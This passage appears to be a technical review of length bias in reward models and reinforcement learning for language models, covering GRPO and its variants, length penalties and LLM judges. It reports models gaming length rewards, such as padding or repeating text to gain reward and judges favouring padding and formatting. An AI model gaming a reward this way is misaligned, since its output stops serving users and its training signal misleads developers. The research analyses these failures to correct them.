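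Most earlier corrections for length bias assume that reward rises linearly with length. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone and found that the reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. Their method alternates between updating this network and training the reward model so that its rewards are uncorrelated with the network's predictions.

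The effect is easiest to see by splitting the test pairs according to which response was longer:

| Reward model (Qwen2.5-7B) | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Fitted curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

Overall accuracy would not reveal the bias, because it is almost the same for all four. The preferred response was longer in 58% of the pairs, so a reward model that favours length can offset its errors on the other pairs with correct answers on these. When the preference labels came from the model corrected by the fitted curve, the trained policy's responses averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and its length-controlled win rate was 62.2% instead of 58.6%.

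Zhao and colleagues concede that the right correlation between preference and length may not be zero. People often value detail, and some explicitly ask for it. A method that removes the correlation entirely will then also remove some of the reward for detail that people want.

### Have recent reward models overcorrected?

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they produced a short correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words and the short ones 171. An unbiased reward model should score both correct versions above the incorrect answer equally often.

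An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two answers were of similar length, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several of the newer models were less likely to prefer the correct answer when it was padded, which Fein and colleagues link to training data selected to discourage verbosity. It is reasonable to penalize padding, but not so heavily that a short wrong answer beats a long right one.

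The correlations also seem much weaker than in 2023. Among responses to the same general prompt, the average size of the correlation between reward and length was 0.10 across the five models, compared with 0.55–0.72 for the reward models of Singhal and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the prompts and policies differ.

Fein and colleagues corrected the remaining bias without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations for padded and short correct answers, took the difference as a "length direction", and removed that component before the model calculated its score. This reduced the average correlation to 0.04 and improved length-controlled win rates for four of the five models when each chose the best of 64 responses.

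A length correction can look successful across all prompts but fail among responses to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Across all prompts, the method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four of the newer reward models ended up favouring shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, so these are the correlations that affect the policy.

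Lamparth and colleagues also found that penalizing length can make a model more overconfident. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO and a recent reward model, with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty shortened responses from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

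Their explanation is that hedges take up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already score hedged answers lower. Some of the drop in accuracy may also have come from shorter responses leaving out useful working. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so the model probably hadn't lost much knowledge. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of bias correction, and none reported enough measurements to rule out a similar shift.

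### Do model judges still favour length?

Language models are now often used as judges, to evaluate policies and to supply preference labels. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of these judges, including leading models from early 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of human-rated comparisons, the correlation between the difference in length between responses and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every model.

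*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found very different results for some of the same models. Its test used 50 pairs in which one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. On a scale from −1 (always choosing the shorter response) to +1 (always choosing the longer), Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards shorter responses at −0.12, although 50 pairs are too few to establish a preference that small.

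The tests measure different things. The pairs in MT-Bench differ in many ways besides length, which can hide a bias that appears when nothing else separates the responses. Norman and colleagues' correlations are also so uniformly close to zero that their measure may not be sensitive enough. Soumik's test is smaller but isolates length better, so it is stronger evidence that some judges still reward padding. All five judges in that test also recognised useful length, choosing a complete response over a cut-off version of it at least 88% of the time.

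Lists, headings and bold text can earn reward in the same way as length, because they often accompany good answers and are easy to add. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures such biases by counting bold markers, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. When Soumik gave five judges the same content with and without formatting, four favoured the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while the fifth, GPT-4o, scored only +0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, and the same four judges chose it 73–97% of the time. These four judges' bias towards formatting was at least about as strong as their bias towards length, and usually much stronger. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set for both biases, built from real comparisons in which people rejected the longer or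 more heavily formatted response.

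## Why do responses grow when only correctness is rewarded?

Responses often grow even when a right answer scores 1 at any length. Unlike many reward models, such a correctness reward has no learned bias toward long responses. Some of the growth probably helps models solve harder problems. Some comes from how common training algorithms weight long and short responses, which can discourage a model from ending a wrong answer early.

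### Growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer throughout training while its accuracy improved. Many researchers took this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its own work. In support of this reading, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the count of words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

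Xie and colleagues saw similar growth on their knights-and-knaves puzzles. The average response rose almost linearly from 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first 1,000 training steps, and the model began to reconsider its reasoning and explore alternative solutions. Puzzles with more people have more cases to rule out, so some of the extra length may have been necessary.

A count of reflective words is weak evidence, because it rises with length even if such words make up the same share of the text. Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 MATH questions and measured the average length of the responses in characters:

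| Responses | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

If responses grew about as much in training as they did on these questions, reflective words did not become a larger share of the text. Liu and colleagues also found that the base model already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. Length alone less easily explains why "wait" appeared later, at a particular stage of training.

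### How GRPO weights long and short responses

Liu and colleagues proposed another explanation for the growth, based on the GRPO formula. Without clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\rho_{i,t}$$

where $G$ is the group size, $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio used in clipping. Each token therefore has a weight of $A_i/|o_i|$.

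If one of four responses in a group is correct, it has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. Each token has a weight of −0.0058 in a wrong response of 100 tokens and −0.00058 in one of 1,000 tokens, so the penalty per token is ten times smaller in the longer response.

Suppose half the wrong responses to a problem stop after 100 tokens and half continue to 1,000. At the 100-token point, the update discourages both stopping and continuing, but GRPO discourages stopping ten times as strongly, so the model learns to continue. If every token had the same weight, the two effects would cancel.

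The effect reverses for correct responses. Each token has a weight of +0.0173 in a 100-token correct response but +0.00173 in a 1,000-token one, so the model learns to stop sooner. The bias should therefore make wrong responses longer and correct ones shorter.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that this account overlooks the sum over tokens, which grows along with the length it is divided by. They are right that a response as a whole has the same total weight at any length. But the choice to stop or continue happens at a single token, and that token's weight shrinks as the response gets longer.

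### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), replaces the division by response length with division by a constant, such as the token limit. It also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. In the example, every token of the correct response then has an advantage of +0.75 and every token of a wrong one has −0.25, regardless of length.

The second change addresses a separate bias toward problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. GRPO gives these problems extra weight because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16 with one correct response, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so dividing by it multiplies the advantages by about 4. With eight correct responses, the multiplier is only 2.

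Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO against GRPO by training the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with each algorithm. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no format reward. Responses got longer under both algorithms as the training reward rose. When the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics tests, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong responses than the one trained with GRPO, and its accuracy was similar.

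A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining gave a similar result. Under GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, which could look like long reasoning emerging. Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length, and accuracy still rose.

These experiments are good evidence that GRPO adds tokens that don't improve accuracy. They don't establish that dividing by length is the only cause, because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once. Responses also grew under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, and the experiments don't fully explain that growth.

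The length of R1-Zero's correct answers is also hard to explain on this account. They were eight times as long as the base model's, although the bias favours short correct answers. A shift towards harder problems explains little of this, because even the base model's wrong answers averaged only about 1,000 characters. The tendency to continue that a model learns from wrong responses may spread to correct ones, because a model often can't detect whether its reasoning so far is right. Or the longer working may have been useful.

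Several groups reproduced R1-Zero's growth with PPO instead of GRPO, but at least two of them still divided by response length, as GRPO does, even though PPO's formula doesn't. Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined: three general training libraries (TRL, OpenRLHF and verl) and the code for two of the replications, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Those two replications therefore don't rule out the division as a cause of the growth. Liu and colleagues suspect that the practice came from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of equal length, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant.

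DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives long and short responses the same divisor. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses this rule. In its method, a teacher model finds the first mistake in a wrong response so that training can treat the valid steps before it more leniently. The method does not positively reinforce those steps, to avoid what Han, Wang and colleagues call length hacking. Parts of an update other than the divisor can therefore also encourage length.

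### Do wrong answers teach a model not to stop?

The update that makes a wrong response less likely also lowers the probability of the end-of-text token that stopped it. Fatemi and colleagues prove that, for any response with a negative advantage, lowering this probability reduces the GRPO loss. But lowering the probability of the tokens that continued the response also reduces the loss, so the proof doesn't establish that responses will grow overall.

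Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tested the effect of negative updates directly in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, one solution for reaching 16 with 4, 3, 2 and 2 is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The reward was 0.1 for a well-formed answer plus 0.9 for a correct one.

The main experiments didn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. With this division added, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses grew faster and stayed longer. Two further runs kept the division but used only the positive or only the negative advantages. Response length in the positive-only run was similar to that in the run without the division, while the negative-only run reproduced the growth.

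Early in training the model almost never solved a puzzle, so nearly all its rewards were 0 or 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation of these similar rewards makes the advantages up to 20 times as large. Park and colleagues conclude that large negative updates lowered the probability of the end token, which normally follows the closing answer tag. The model then tended to keep writing after giving its answer, so better reasoning can't explain this part of the growth.

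The division also hurt the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final accuracy, which was 60% with it and 85% without. It did not hurt the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy, which was 86% with it and 84% without.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler algorithm. The method samples responses from the current model, then raises the probability of the correct ones. A second version also lowers the probability of the wrong ones. On Countdown, the first version kept correct and wrong responses at similar lengths. Under both the second version and GRPO, correct responses grew slightly, while wrong ones first shortened and then grew substantially.

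The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 54% of the Countdown test problems when trained only on correct responses, compared with 66% when trained on both correct and wrong ones. A model a third of that size did better when trained only on correct responses, solving 44% compared with 38%. Wrong responses can therefore help a model learn, even if they also make it wordier.

Samineni and colleagues attribute longer responses to the way GRPO spreads a response's advantage evenly over its tokens and scales it by length. Their experiment leaves out wrong responses, which removes both the negative updates and any bias in how GRPO weights them, so it doesn't isolate this cause.

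Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, come closer to separating the two. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on only its correct responses or only its wrong ones. They did this with both standard GRPO and a version that corrects the length bias. They then measured how much each model's accuracy dropped when the token limit at test time was cut from 32,768 to 8,192. A larger drop suggests that the model relies more on long responses.

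| Training | Loss on AIME 2024 (points) | Loss on AMC 2023 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses, standard GRPO | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Correct responses, standard GRPO | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Wrong responses, bias corrected | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Correct responses, bias corrected | 3.7 | 2.6 |

Training only on wrong responses made the model more dependent on length than training only on correct ones, both with and without the division by length. Removing the division narrowed this gap by about 20–30%, so most of it had another cause. The evidence is indirect because the table reports accuracy rather than length, and the gaps are only one or two points. But it suggests that negative updates can encourage long responses even without the division.

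### PPO on problems the model never solves

Fatemi and colleagues studied what happens when every answer is wrong. They used PPO to train the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve in many attempts. Every response got a reward of −0.5. The training loss fell as responses grew longer.

Their explanation uses the way PPO passes the final reward back to earlier tokens. The credit fades by a factor $\lambda$, usually 0.95, with each step back from the end, so most of it goes to roughly the last 20 tokens. If $T$ is the number of tokens and $R$ is the difference between the final reward and what the value network predicted just before the end, the average loss is approximately proportional to

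$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}.$$

With $R = -0.5$, the loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000, so a longer wrong response has a lower loss. When $R$ is positive, a shorter response has a lower loss.

The $T$ in the formula comes from averaging the loss over the response, which is the same division by length that Liu and colleagues found in the PPO implementations. If the algorithm divided by a constant instead, the main term would hardly depend on length. This explanation therefore overlaps with Liu and colleagues' account, although Fatemi and colleagues present it as an alternative.

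The correlation between loss and length is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula divides by length. The loss would fall as responses grew, whatever the cause. The push toward longer responses should also fade once the value network learns to predict −0.5, since $R$ would then be close to 0. A run on the same four problems with a constant divisor would be a better test.

When a model never solves a problem, GRPO gives every response an advantage of 0, so only the KL penalty remains. Fatemi and colleagues found that a model trained on such problems quickly collapsed to outputs of fewer than 80 tokens, probably because shorter responses incur a smaller penalty. Under GRPO, negative updates can therefore make responses longer only if they come from problems that the model occasionally solves.

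### The same division can shorten responses

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), a different group from the creators of Dr. GRPO, argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that GRPO's length bias isn't very significant because the contributions of correct and wrong responses generally balance. In the example above, the three wrong responses have a combined advantage of about −1.73, which offsets the correct one's +1.73. If correct and wrong responses were equally long and the model couldn't tell them apart, the pushes to write more and to write less would cancel.

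This argument is sound for average length, but it doesn't rule out wrong responses getting longer. A model that can partly recognise when an attempt is failing could learn to continue failing attempts and stop sooner on the others. Liu, Yin and colleagues didn't test their claim by removing the length division from GRPO, so Dr. GRPO's results are still the more direct evidence, at least for small models.

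Their main concern is Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO designed to train mixture-of-experts models more stably. These are networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. GSPO also divides by length, but it calculates one probability ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i)$ are the probabilities of the response under the current policy and the one that wrote it. If this ratio moves too far in the direction the update favours, clipping removes the whole response from the update. In practice, trainers usually allow more room for increases in probability than for decreases, so clipping removes more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and because the division by length favours short correct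 responses, the model writes less.

Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, with GRPO and with GSPO, keeping all other settings the same. Response length grew under GRPO but collapsed under GSPO. When they added competition mathematics to the visual training problems, responses grew under GSPO too, which they attribute to the more complex reasoning the mathematics required.

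The correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels GSPO's division by length. The table compares GSPO with LUSPO on two text models. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics tests for the first model and two for the second.

| Model | GSPO tokens | LUSPO tokens | GSPO accuracy | LUSPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
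| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0% | 80.0% |

Removing the division made responses longer in LUSPO but limited their growth in Dr. GRPO, so the direction of the bias depends on whether correct or wrong responses have more influence on the update. Accuracy rose with length, so GSPO may have been cutting useful reasoning. But LUSPO also gives long responses more influence on each update, which could have improved accuracy in other ways. The reward included small terms for format and excessive length, but they were the same for both algorithms.

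### When correctness training shortens responses

Responses don't always grow, even with standard algorithms. Xin and colleagues saw responses shorten early in training with correctness rewards as their model dropped redundant text. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), reinforcement learning on instruction-tuned models improved accuracy, but responses shortened sharply at the start and then stayed short.

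A tight token limit can have the same effect, since a response cut off before the answer earns no reward. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that a reasoning model's responses became progressively shorter when it was trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. In Park and colleagues' experiments, smaller models often stopped reasoning once they had learned to earn the format reward, though in some runs they later started again.

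Fatemi and colleagues shortened responses by training on problems the model sometimes solved. They reasoned that correct responses to such problems would increasingly push the model toward shorter responses. The three training sets each had four AIME problems, with average solution rates of 16%, 25% and 38%. Accuracy rose and responses shortened on all three sets, with both PPO and GRPO.

They then used PPO to train the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on just eight MATH problems:

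| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 40.6% | 53.1% | 2,597 | 821 |

The average response was less than half as long, and average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The rise came entirely from MMLU. Accuracy on the three mathematics tests fell by one to three points, so the shortening may have removed a little useful reasoning. The reward also penalised answers without a box, so part of the MMLU gain could come from a change in format. Even so, the model lost little accuracy with less than half the tokens, which suggests that much of its earlier output was unnecessary. The model had learned its long style by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the result doesn't show how much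 of the growth in R1-Zero's responses was unnecessary.

### How much of the growth is useful?

Responses may grow because models learn to take the extra steps that harder problems can need, and some results fit this view. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasons before judging other models' responses. After reinforcement learning, its judgements lengthened most on reasoning tasks, where its accuracy also improved greatly. They barely lengthened on ordinary chat and became slightly shorter on safety questions. A general bias towards length probably wouldn't produce this pattern.

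*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a similar link between length and accuracy during training. The developers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a response limit of 8,000 tokens, which forced it to compress its reasoning and temporarily lowered its accuracy. When they raised the limit to 16,000, the average response grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. Both then levelled off. The longer responses probably helped, but the higher limit also changed which responses could earn a reward, so the added length may not account for the whole gain.

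Researchers need to hold problem difficulty constant to separate useful steps from length inflation. *Ring-Zero* does this by tracking simple questions that the model already answers correctly on its first attempt. Responses to these questions kept growing as training continued, which the model's developers call "length inertia". The model didn't need the extra tokens to find the answer, although they could have made it slightly more reliable. The model has a trillion parameters, so inflation isn't confined to the small models used in most of the other experiments.

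To control for difficulty, Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero's responses with and without reflection to the same question. They took questions on which the model had reflected at least once in eight attempts and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. This doesn't prove that reflection is useless, since a model may reflect more when an attempt is already going badly, but it does mean that more reflection can't be taken as a sign of better reasoning.

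Lowering the token limit at test time gives a rough measure of how much a model depends on its longest responses. Mu and colleagues' distilled model scored 28.8% on AIME 2024 before further training, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. After training on both correct and wrong responses, it scored 36.4% with the same limit and 32.0% with a quarter of that limit (8,192 tokens), still above its original score. Training also used the 8,192-token limit, so the model probably learned in part to finish within it.

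None of these measurements shows what caused the growth. To find the cause, researchers need to compare runs that differ only in how the algorithm weights length, on the same problems and at the same accuracy. Liu and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO comes close to this. The clearest case of inflation is the tokens that GRPO added after its reward had levelled off and that Dr. GRPO didn't add. The growth under both algorithms while the reward was rising was more likely to be useful.

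Counting the tokens after the model first states its final answer also helps detect inflation. Extra steps on a hard problem normally come before the answer, but the growth that Park and colleagues traced to the end token came after it. A model can also pad its working before the answer, so a low count doesn't rule out inflation.

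## What happens when length is part of the reward?

Some trainers reward longer responses to make a model reason more, and others penalise them to save computation. Rewards for length have often led to truncated or repetitive text. Penalties have cut responses by a third or more with little loss of accuracy, but some have caused accuracy to collapse. The result depends largely on how the penalty treats wrong answers and how the training algorithm scales rewards within a group.

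### Rewarding longer responses

The simplest length reward grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Xin and colleagues tested a version from earlier work, which adds the length $L$, as a fraction of the limit $L_{\max}$, to the correctness reward:

$$R = R_{\text{correctness}} + \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

Responses grew so quickly that by step 54 the length limit cut off 52.9% of them. Many of these stopped before reaching an answer, and accuracy fell sharply.

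The correctness term is too weak to stop a model from filling the length limit without answering. Suppose a model uses a quarter of the limit and is right half the time. Its average reward is 0.25 for length plus 0.5 for correctness, or 0.75. If it instead writes until the limit cuts it off and never answers, it gets 1.

Xin and colleagues avoid this problem with a length reward that falls after a turning point $p$. When they moved the turning point to the limit ($p = 1.0$), responses again grew towards the limit and were cut off. With $p = 0.1$, responses shrank throughout training, and accuracy declined after an initial rise. The position mattered little for values of $p$ from 0.4 to 0.8, where the average score on the main tests stayed between 55.4% and 57.4%.

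Xin and colleagues also replaced the curve with two straight lines that have the same peak at half the limit and the same value at the limit. The average score was 51.0%, compared with 56.8% for the curve. They consider this close enough to the 53.0% from correctness training to conclude that the exact shape doesn't matter. But the format reward alone gave 51.6%, so adding the straight-line length reward didn't improve the score. These are single runs, so both the difference between the two shapes and the curve's lead over format alone may be due to chance.

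A model can also earn a length reward by repeating itself. In one example, the model has to find a nonzero number $x$ that makes two ratios of dog walkers' pay equal. It sets up the wrong equation, gets $x = 0$, and then solves the same equation repeatedly. The repeated passage includes a sentence about rechecking the problem, so the repetition also raises the count of reflective words.

Xin and colleagues looked for such behaviour by measuring the longest passage that occurs more than once in a response, relative to the response's length. On MATH-500 this ratio was high before training, mainly because of the repeated boxed answers described earlier. It fell within 15 steps under both the combined format and length reward and the correctness reward, and stayed stable afterwards. This is good evidence against widespread word-for-word repetition. However, the ratio would not detect padding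 that rephrases earlier text, and averaging it over 500 problems could hide repetition on the hardest ones.

### Short right answers and long wrong ones

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, designed a reward to make models write longer reasoning on problems they are unlikely to solve. They started with versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on long worked solutions. When the reward depended only on correctness, both models' responses grew until they filled the 16,000-token context window, and accuracy fell.

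Their cosine reward favours short right answers over long ones, but penalises short wrong answers more than long ones. For a response of length $L$ below the limit, it is

$$r(L) = r_L + \frac{r_0 - r_L}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at zero length and $r_L$ is the reward just below the limit. In most runs, the reward went from 2 down to 1 for right answers and from −10 up to 0 for wrong ones. A response that reached the limit got −10.

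| Share of the limit used | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.98 | −9.76 |
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 90% | 1.02 | −0.24 |

For the Llama model, the cosine reward kept length and training accuracy much steadier than the plain reward did, and test scores improved. The Qwen model's training collapsed with the plain reward. The cosine reward, together with a repetition penalty, raised its MATH-500 score from 84.0% to 85.9% and its AIME 2024 score from 24.4% to 26.9%.

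With enough training, however, the Llama model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating text. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was exploring fewer approaches.

The reward values help explain why this happened on hard questions. Suppose extra text doesn't change the probability $p$ that a response is right. Lengthening the response from nothing to just under the limit then lowers the average reward by $p \times 1$ through right answers and raises it by $(1-p) \times 10$ through wrong ones. Padding therefore has a net benefit on any problem the model solves less than 10/11 (about 91%) of the time, as long as the response stops before the limit. Yeo and colleagues also observed that the upward pressure on length was greatest when training accuracy was low.

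Their repetition penalty detects any run of 40 tokens that has already occurred in the response and subtracts 0.05 for each token in the repeat. Copying a 100-token passage word for word therefore lowers the reward by 5 points. The penalty made responses shorter and improved test scores, although a model could still avoid it by rephrasing.

The penalty worked best when it affected mainly the tokens close to the repetition. On MATH-500, the Llama model scored 55.7% when the penalty applied equally to all earlier tokens, and 58.0% when it shrank by 0.1% with each token of distance from the repetition. The reward for a right answer, however, had to apply strongly to distant tokens too. When it shrank by 1% per token, the model scored 47.9%, below its 50.4% from before reinforcement learning, because it had started to abandon approaches that didn't lead to an answer immediately.

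Yeo and colleagues also tried a reward for correct answers that increased with length, from 0 at zero length to 10 at the length limit. Response length grew explosively, and the model became worse at finishing within the context window. Lowering the reward for correct answers relative to the penalty for wrong ones also lengthened responses. Yeo and colleagues compare this to risk aversion, since a model with more to lose from a wrong answer needs to be more confident before it stops.

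### Four ways to control length

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, write most length penalties as $R + \lambda S$, where $R$ is the task reward, $S$ depends on the length $\ell$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The reward for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

$$S = \begin{cases} 0.5 - v & \text{if right} \\ \min(0,\ 0.5 - v) & \text{if wrong} \end{cases} \qquad v = \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

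With $\lambda = 1$, a right answer gains 0.5 if it is the shortest response and loses 0.5 if it is the longest. A wrong answer gains nothing for being short but loses up to 0.5 for being long.

DAPO's soft penalty applies only near the limit $\ell_T$, inside a buffer of $\ell_C$ tokens:

$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell \le \ell_T - \ell_C \\ \dfrac{\ell_T - \ell_C - \ell}{\ell_C} & \text{if } \ell_T - \ell_C < \ell \le \ell_T \\ -1 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_T \end{cases}$$

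In the DAPO run described earlier, the limit was 20,480 tokens and the buffer 4,096. A response of 16,384 tokens receives no penalty, and one of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. The penalty discourages responses that would end in truncation, but it does not discourage a model from using 10,000 tokens where 2,000 would do.

L1, a method by Aggarwal and Welleck, penalises the distance from a target length:

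$$S = -\,\lvert \ell - \ell_T \rvert$$

It therefore discourages responses that are too short or too long. This suits an application that needs a predictable length, but the target must be long enough for the problem.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalise only right answers:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{right}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

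The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of right answers to the same problem, and $\sigma$ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a right answer of average length gets 0.9, the longest possible right answer gets 0.8, and every wrong answer gets 0.

Arora and Zanette trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for 100 steps. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to MATH-500 problems shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by about 1%. With $\alpha = 0.2$, its AIME 2024 responses shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, or 36%, and accuracy fell by 2%. The strongest setting, $\alpha = 0.4$, shortened responses faster and reduced accuracy more.

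The penalty caused only part of this, because responses also got shorter with $\alpha = 0$. Compared with that run, training with $\alpha = 0.2$ cut token use by 22% on AIME 2024 and 77% on GSM8K. The cuts were largest on easy problems, which is what a trainer would want.

Arora and Zanette also prove that the penalty need not reduce accuracy. If a model can represent any distribution over responses, and each problem has at least one correct response available, the policy that maximises the penalised reward always answers correctly. The proof does not establish whether training will reach that policy.

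### When a short wrong answer wins

An additive length penalty can make training favour a short wrong answer over a long right one. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the penalty subtracts 0.0003 per token. If a group contains a right answer of 4,000 tokens and a wrong one of 200, the right answer gets 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the wrong one gets 0 − 0.06 = −0.06. This happens whenever the right answer's extra length penalty exceeds the reward for being right.

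| Reward | Right, 4,000 tokens | Wrong, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 per token off every answer | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| 0.0003 per token off right answers only | −0.20 | 0 |
| Arora and Zanette, $\alpha = 0.2$ | At least 0.80 | 0 |
| Rescaled by length, $\alpha = 0.33$ | 0.61 | 0 |

Restricting the penalty to right answers doesn't solve the problem by itself. It works for Arora and Zanette because their penalty can't exceed $\alpha$, which is less than 1. The last row uses Li and colleagues' method, which multiplies the reward by a positive factor, so right answers always score above 0 and wrong ones stay at 0.

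Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Self-Aligned Reward*, using O1-Pruner, a method that rewards brevity whether or not the answer is right. They calculated average advantages for different kinds of answer to 200 mathematics questions, with a length weight of 1. A wrong five-token answer with no reasoning had an advantage of +0.04, while a partly correct 457-token solution that ended in a wrong answer had −1.28, so training would slightly reinforce the blind guess. The example illustrates a risk rather than something their models did, because they wrote the five-token answers themselves and trained with a much lower length weight of 0.05.

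With the same weight of 1, Arora and Zanette's reward gave every kind of wrong answer an advantage of −0.65 and a correct but wordy answer of 236 tokens an advantage of −0.11. A strong length penalty can therefore discourage right answers even when it never favours wrong ones.

### How normalisation magnifies a small penalty

Under GRPO, giving length a small weight to keep right answers ahead does not weaken the length penalty when every answer in a group is wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, as it does for a small format reward. In such a group, answers of 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens have advantages of about +1.13, +0.56, −0.14 and −1.55, however small the penalty per token.

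With a weight of 1, the Kimi k1.5 length penalty never ranks a wrong answer above a right one. But if all the answers in a group are wrong, the shorter ones still get higher advantages. Li and colleagues tried this penalty and saw training collapse, which they blame on adding a length term that doesn't depend on success.

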